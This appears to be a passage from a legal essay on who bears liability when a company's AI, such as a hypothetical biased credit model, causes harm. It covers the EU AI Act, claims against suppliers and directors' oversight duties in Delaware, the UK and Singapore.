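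The EU's AI Act goes further and applies to companies outside the EU whose systems affect its market. It sets the strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which according to the National Law Review include those that assess credit. Providers, meaning those who develop such systems or have them developed, must look for harmful bias in their data, correct it, and prepare technical documentation. A legal note on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, explains that deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it to judge people's creditworthiness.

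These duties should produce much of the information Yap and Lim want, but mainly for officials. The technical documentation is for national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems, and anti-discrimination authorities can request access to it. None of these duties requires a lender to tell the public which fairness metric it chose or why.

They have also been delayed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties, due to start on 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A European bank that launched its credit model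 before December 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting these duties.

The same regulation does make it easier to test for bias. EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive details such as race and health, which a company may need to compare groups. The European Union now allows deployers of high-risk systems to use such details where strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias, but does not require them to look for it. A company that relies on this permission must not give other parties access to the sensitive data, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It apparently could not share the data with the independent auditor Yap and Lim have in mind, let alone publish them.

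## Who is liable when a company's AI fails, and could it be the directors?

If a company's AI harms someone, that person will usually claim against the company, which may then try to recover its loss from the supplier. Claims against directors are rarer, because directors owe their duties to the company, not to its customers.

In this example, the imaginary bank, which lends mainly to individuals, has given its supplier ten years of loan records to train the credit model. For two years, the model refuses creditworthy applicants from one ethnic minority twice as often as other creditworthy applicants. The complaints team notices and tells a manager, but the directors never receive or ask for a report on the model. When the story comes out, the bank pays $40 million: $25 million in compensation, a $10 million fine and $5 million for a new model.

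### The company's liability to outsiders

Chiu and Lim thought claims by outsiders would be harder to predict than contract claims. Lawyers disagree about whether a deployer should be liable for a model's decision when nobody can trace how the model reached it. Some want victims paid from insurance or a common fund regardless of fault, while others would adapt existing negligence law.

If negligence applies, courts must decide what reasonable care means for people who no longer make each decision. The person in a self-driving car may have a duty to watch the road and take over when necessary, but not to steer. By the same reasoning, the bank might have to monitor its model but not check every refusal.

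The victim must also show that somebody's fault caused the harm. Chiu and Lim cite one scholar who would relax the causation test to reach the people who designed or set up the system. Another thinks the ordinary test can work, but only if the system's decisions are fully transparent. Contributory negligence, which reduces damages when the victim was also careless, is uncertain too. Courts know how to apply it to a pedestrian who steps in front of a human driver, but not to one whom a self-driving car fails to recognise as a pedestrian.

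Courts have since handled such cases better than this list might suggest. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, finds that they examine how the company designed, controlled and supervised its system, rather than whether the AI itself did wrong. A Canadian tribunal, for example, held Air Canada responsible for incorrect information from its website's chatbot. Petrin expects real gaps in liability to be rare. They could arise if everyone took reasonable care and unforeseeable harm still followed, or if an offence requires an intention that nobody had.

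Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, the bank's applicants could claim indirect discrimination without proving negligence, unless the bank could justify its use of the model.

Neither the applicants nor the bank could use the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI. Manufacturers will be liable for defects without proof of carelessness, and judges may presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Discrimination or financial loss alone is not enough.

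### What the company can recover from its supplier

Tyndaris, an investment firm, had a supercomputer that was supposed to judge investors' mood from news and social media and trade accordingly. *B2B Artificial Intelligence Transactions* (Lim 2022) puts VWM's losses at about US$22 million. The questions in the court filings included whether Tyndaris had the expertise to run the system, had tested it properly and had operated it as the contract required. A judge could answer all of these without knowing why the machine chose a particular trade.

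In English law, a business customer's rights depend on whether it bought goods or a service. Under the Sale of Goods Act 1979, goods must be of satisfactory quality and reasonably fit for their purpose, and the seller is liable if they are not, however careful it was. Under the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982, a supplier of services need only use reasonable care and skill.

Lim thinks most AI contracts between businesses are for services. The customer mainly pays for skilled work, often receives only a licence to use the software, and may help build the system by providing data. He argues that strict liability would ignore the customer's part in any failure.

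The cases are less clear. English courts have treated software as goods when it came on a disk or inside a machine, but in 2018 the Court of Appeal held that downloaded software was not goods. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in the same litigation in 2021, although that dispute concerned the rules on commercial agents. There seems to be little reason for a bank's rights to depend on whether its supplier delivered the software on a disk or as a download.

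Lim proposes that courts look at who was responsible for each stage of a system's life. The contract should settle this, but if it does not, he would give responsibility to whoever is best placed to take it:

- **Data management:** both sides, since both may choose, label and supply data.
- **Development and implementation:** mainly the supplier, which trains and tests the model, though the customer must use it properly.
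- **External threats, such as hacking:** the customer.

He also wants the two sides to keep joint records of what data went into the system, where they came from and who changed them. In the example, both sides were probably at fault, because the bank provided loan records with few minority borrowers and the supplier failed to test the model on different groups.

Lim's strongest precedent for dividing such a loss is *Trebor Bassett v ADT* (2012), in which a supplier carelessly designed a fire suppression system for a confectionery factory that later burned down. The factory's owner had installed no sprinklers and had not separated the popcorn area from the rest of the building, so the court held it responsible for 75% of the loss. With the same reduction, the bank would recover $10 million of its $40 million loss. If the model counted as goods, a court could not reduce the damages in this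 way to reflect the bank's carelessness, so the bank might recover everything, or nothing if its own conduct had caused the loss.

A supplier might argue that machine learning is unpredictable, so nobody can prove that the supplier's carelessness caused the failure. Lim answers that this argument would protect every AI supplier from every claim. He suggests that courts compensate the customer for losing the chance of a benefit, even if the customer cannot prove that a better system would have delivered it. English courts generally use this approach where the outcome depended on what a third party would have done. It is better suited to a claim over a marketing tool that lost sales than to the bank's claim, since the bank has to explain why it paid compensation and a fine.

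The supplier may also have excluded its liability in the contract. In 2021, Chiu and Lim thought courts might uphold such clauses between businesses, but a year later Lim was more doubtful, at least about clauses that exclude all liability. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires these exclusions to be reasonable, and he thinks a total exclusion probably fails that test if the supplier understands the system far better than its customer. A cap on damages, or an exclusion limited to faults in the bank's own data, is more likely to be upheld.

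### What a claimant must prove against the directors

The bank might try to recover its remaining loss from the directors who never asked about the model. In Delaware, it would have to show that they acted in bad faith. Delaware also allows companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do so.

The claimant's best argument would come from *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and three people died after eating its products during a listeria outbreak. Its managers dealt with food inspectors, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular way to hear about the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to the company and the directors had apparently made no effort to oversee it.

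The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Boeing's directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. In both cases, the courts decided only that the claims could go ahead, not that any director had broken the law.

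Fair lending is arguably as central to a consumer lender as food safety is to an ice cream company. If the minutes showed that the directors had never discussed it, the claim might survive. If the directors had received regular compliance reports that left out the model, the claim would probably fail, because the board would still have had a reporting system, even if an incomplete one. The complaints would not help the claim much either, since the directors could not have consciously ignored warnings that reached only a manager.

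In the United Kingdom, carelessness would be enough. The claimant would have to show that a reasonably diligent director of a consumer lender would have asked for reports on the model, that those reports would have revealed the problem, and that the bank would then have fixed it. If the first report would have arrived after six months, the directors would be responsible only for losses from the remaining 18 months.

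Directors might not have to repay the company's fine. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the Court of Appeal prevented a supermarket from recovering a competition penalty from its directors and employees, because the wrongdoing was the company's own. Courts have since changed the law on illegality, so the point is uncertain.

In Singapore, directors could breach their duty of care by being ignorant of the model, as Goh Jin Hian breached his through ignorance. Causation should be easier to prove than it was against Goh, because the bank could have found the unequal refusals by comparing groups in its own records. The directors could still argue that a diligent board might have chosen a fairness metric that the model passed.

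The size of the loss would be harder to establish in Singapore, which has no general law against discrimination in lending, so the bank might owe rejected applicants nothing. If it compensated them voluntarily, as Chiu and Lim recommend, its directors could argue that the bank had chosen to spend the money. In all three places, an applicant's loss of a house would not add to the bank's claim unless the bank had suffered a loss too.

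### Why such claims are rare

A company's board normally decides whether the company sues, and directors seldom choose to sue themselves. A shareholder can bring a derivative action, but any damages go to the company, so the shareholder may spend a lot of money for a slightly higher share price.

The shareholder must also persuade a court to let the claim proceed. In Delaware, shareholders must first ask the board to sue, or give specific reasons why the directors could not consider the request impartially. In the United Kingdom, a judge must refuse permission if a director acting properly would not pursue the claim. Singapore's courts ask whether the shareholder is acting in good faith and whether the action appears to be in the company's interests.

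*ClientEarth v Shell* (2023) is a discouraging example. ClientEarth, an environmental charity with 27 Shell shares, wanted to sue the company's directors over their climate strategy. The High Court in London refused permission, partly because directors have to balance many considerations and judges are poorly placed to do it for them.

Ownership also affects whether directors are sued. Lim (2021), in *Directors' Duties and the Controller's Role in Relation to Climate Change*, notes that the state or a family controls most of Singapore's listed companies. A small shareholder would therefore often be suing directors whom the controlling shareholder chose and still supports. A claim is more likely once somebody else takes charge of the company, such as the liquidators who pursued Goh. A large bank that loses $40 million will probably survive, so its directors will probably never face a claim.

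### How Lim reasoned about climate risk

Lim has dealt with a similar problem before. *Legal Opinion on Directors' Responsibilities and Climate Change under Singapore Law* (Chan, Chun and colleagues, 2021), which Lim co-signed, concluded that directors must consider climate risk under their existing duties. His white paper on Singapore, *Directors' Liability and Climate Risk* (Lim, 2021), explained the reasoning in more detail.

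Lim first argues that climate change can cost a company money through physical damage, the move to a low-carbon economy, and lawsuits. Singapore's government and regulators had recognised these risks and told companies to manage them, so a reasonable director would take them into account. A director who ignores them breaches the duties to be diligent and to act in the company's interests if the risks materially harm its financial performance. Lim adds that the director could face a fine, prison or disqualification, so enforcement does not depend entirely on shareholders' lawsuits.

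This argument relies heavily on regulators' guidelines. In 2020, the MAS asked the boards of financial institutions to approve a framework for environmental risk, assign responsibility for it and make sure managers had the necessary expertise. The guidelines were not binding, but Lim argued that they would "set the standard" for responsible institutions.

Applying this reasoning to AI is an analogy that Lim does not appear to have drawn himself. It fits well in one respect, because the MAS's new guidelines on AI risk set much the same expectations for boards. Once the guidelines take effect, a claimant could argue that a diligent bank director would have followed them and asked for reports on an important credit model.

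The climate argument fits AI less well in other respects. Climate risk affects whole industries, and scientists have documented it for decades. AI risk varies from one system to the next, so a director could read widely about biased algorithms and still not know that the bank's own model was biased. The climate argument also depends on material harm to the company's finances, and $40 million might not be material for a bank that earns billions, however unfair the model's decisions had been to applicants.

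No Singapore court had tested the argument when Lim made it. He found no derivative actions over climate risk in Singapore companies, though he pointed to at least 1,587 climate lawsuits of all kinds around the world. The Commonwealth Climate and Law Initiative, which commissioned the opinion and published the white paper, openly aims to show that company law requires action on climate change. The opinion is therefore closer to a well-argued case for one side than to a judgment, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong. In the white paper, Lim considered how shareholders could enforce the duties, and he returned to enforcement in common law Asia in a 2022 article with Umakanth Varottil.

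### How Strine, Matera and Petrin compare with Lim

Leo Strine, who wrote the *Marchand* decision as Delaware's chief justice, wants directors to start by asking how their company uses AI to make money (*Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, 2025). In his example, a bank's directors should watch the loan-screening system at work, as a loan officer and as a customer would see it, and ask what stops it from using race or gender. They should also give responsibility for these risks to a committee that knows the industry, because audit committees already have too much to do.

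This is close to what Chiu and Lim wanted from boards, and more practical. Strine shares their interest in listening to employees, but he trusts companies less. Chiu and Lim hoped that companies would compensate people voluntarily, whereas Strine would at first make companies strictly liable for the harm their AI causes. Later, companies might escape liability by proving that the system was safer and more reliable than human decisions alone. Lim's preference for fault-based liability between businesses is consistent with this, because a bank, unlike a rejected applicant, can help to build a credit model.

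Matera stays closer to what a Delaware court would probably do today. Directors may rely in good faith on officers, experts and suppliers, but should check from time to time that such reliance is still reasonable. He lists an unexplained lack of change in the number of alerts as one sign that a monitoring tool is failing. If the bank's compliance tool had raised no concerns for two years while complaints doubled, directors who knew both facts would have had reason to ask questions.

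In Matera's account, directors avoid liability if they make an honest effort to oversee AI. Under the Singapore law that Lim applied to climate change, they must also be reasonably competent at it. Chiu and Lim's concept of a responsible company would also require companies to consider the effect on society.

Petrin argues that claims against companies should help to define what directors must do. Once courts have held companies liable for a particular kind of harm, directors elsewhere have notice of it. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), for example, an American court indicated that the supplier of a hiring tool could be liable for discrimination because employers had delegated decisions to it. After that ruling, a bank's directors could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen biased screening software. In Delaware, a claimant would still need evidence that the directors had consciously neglected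 the risk.

This resembles Lim's reasoning on climate change, in which lawsuits and regulators' warnings raise the standard a reasonable director must meet. Petrin also cites Chiu and Lim when he suggests that a demanding test of AI decisions could cover ethics and effects on stakeholders as well as legality.

Petrin discusses *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), a Federal Court of Australia judgment that may be the first to comment directly on directors' own use of AI. The judge accepted that AI could help directors deal with long board papers, but warned them against substituting its summaries for careful reading. The bank's directors could not safely rely on an AI summary of complaints about the credit model if they never looked at the complaints themselves.

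Petrin expects AI to make managers' personal fault less important in the longer term. Companies would owe the duty to use AI safely, and managers would be responsible mainly for setting up good systems and controls. Chiu and Lim wanted human leaders to make the main decisions about AI, but Petrin thinks machines may eventually become so capable that it would be questionable whether having a human "decider" is wise.
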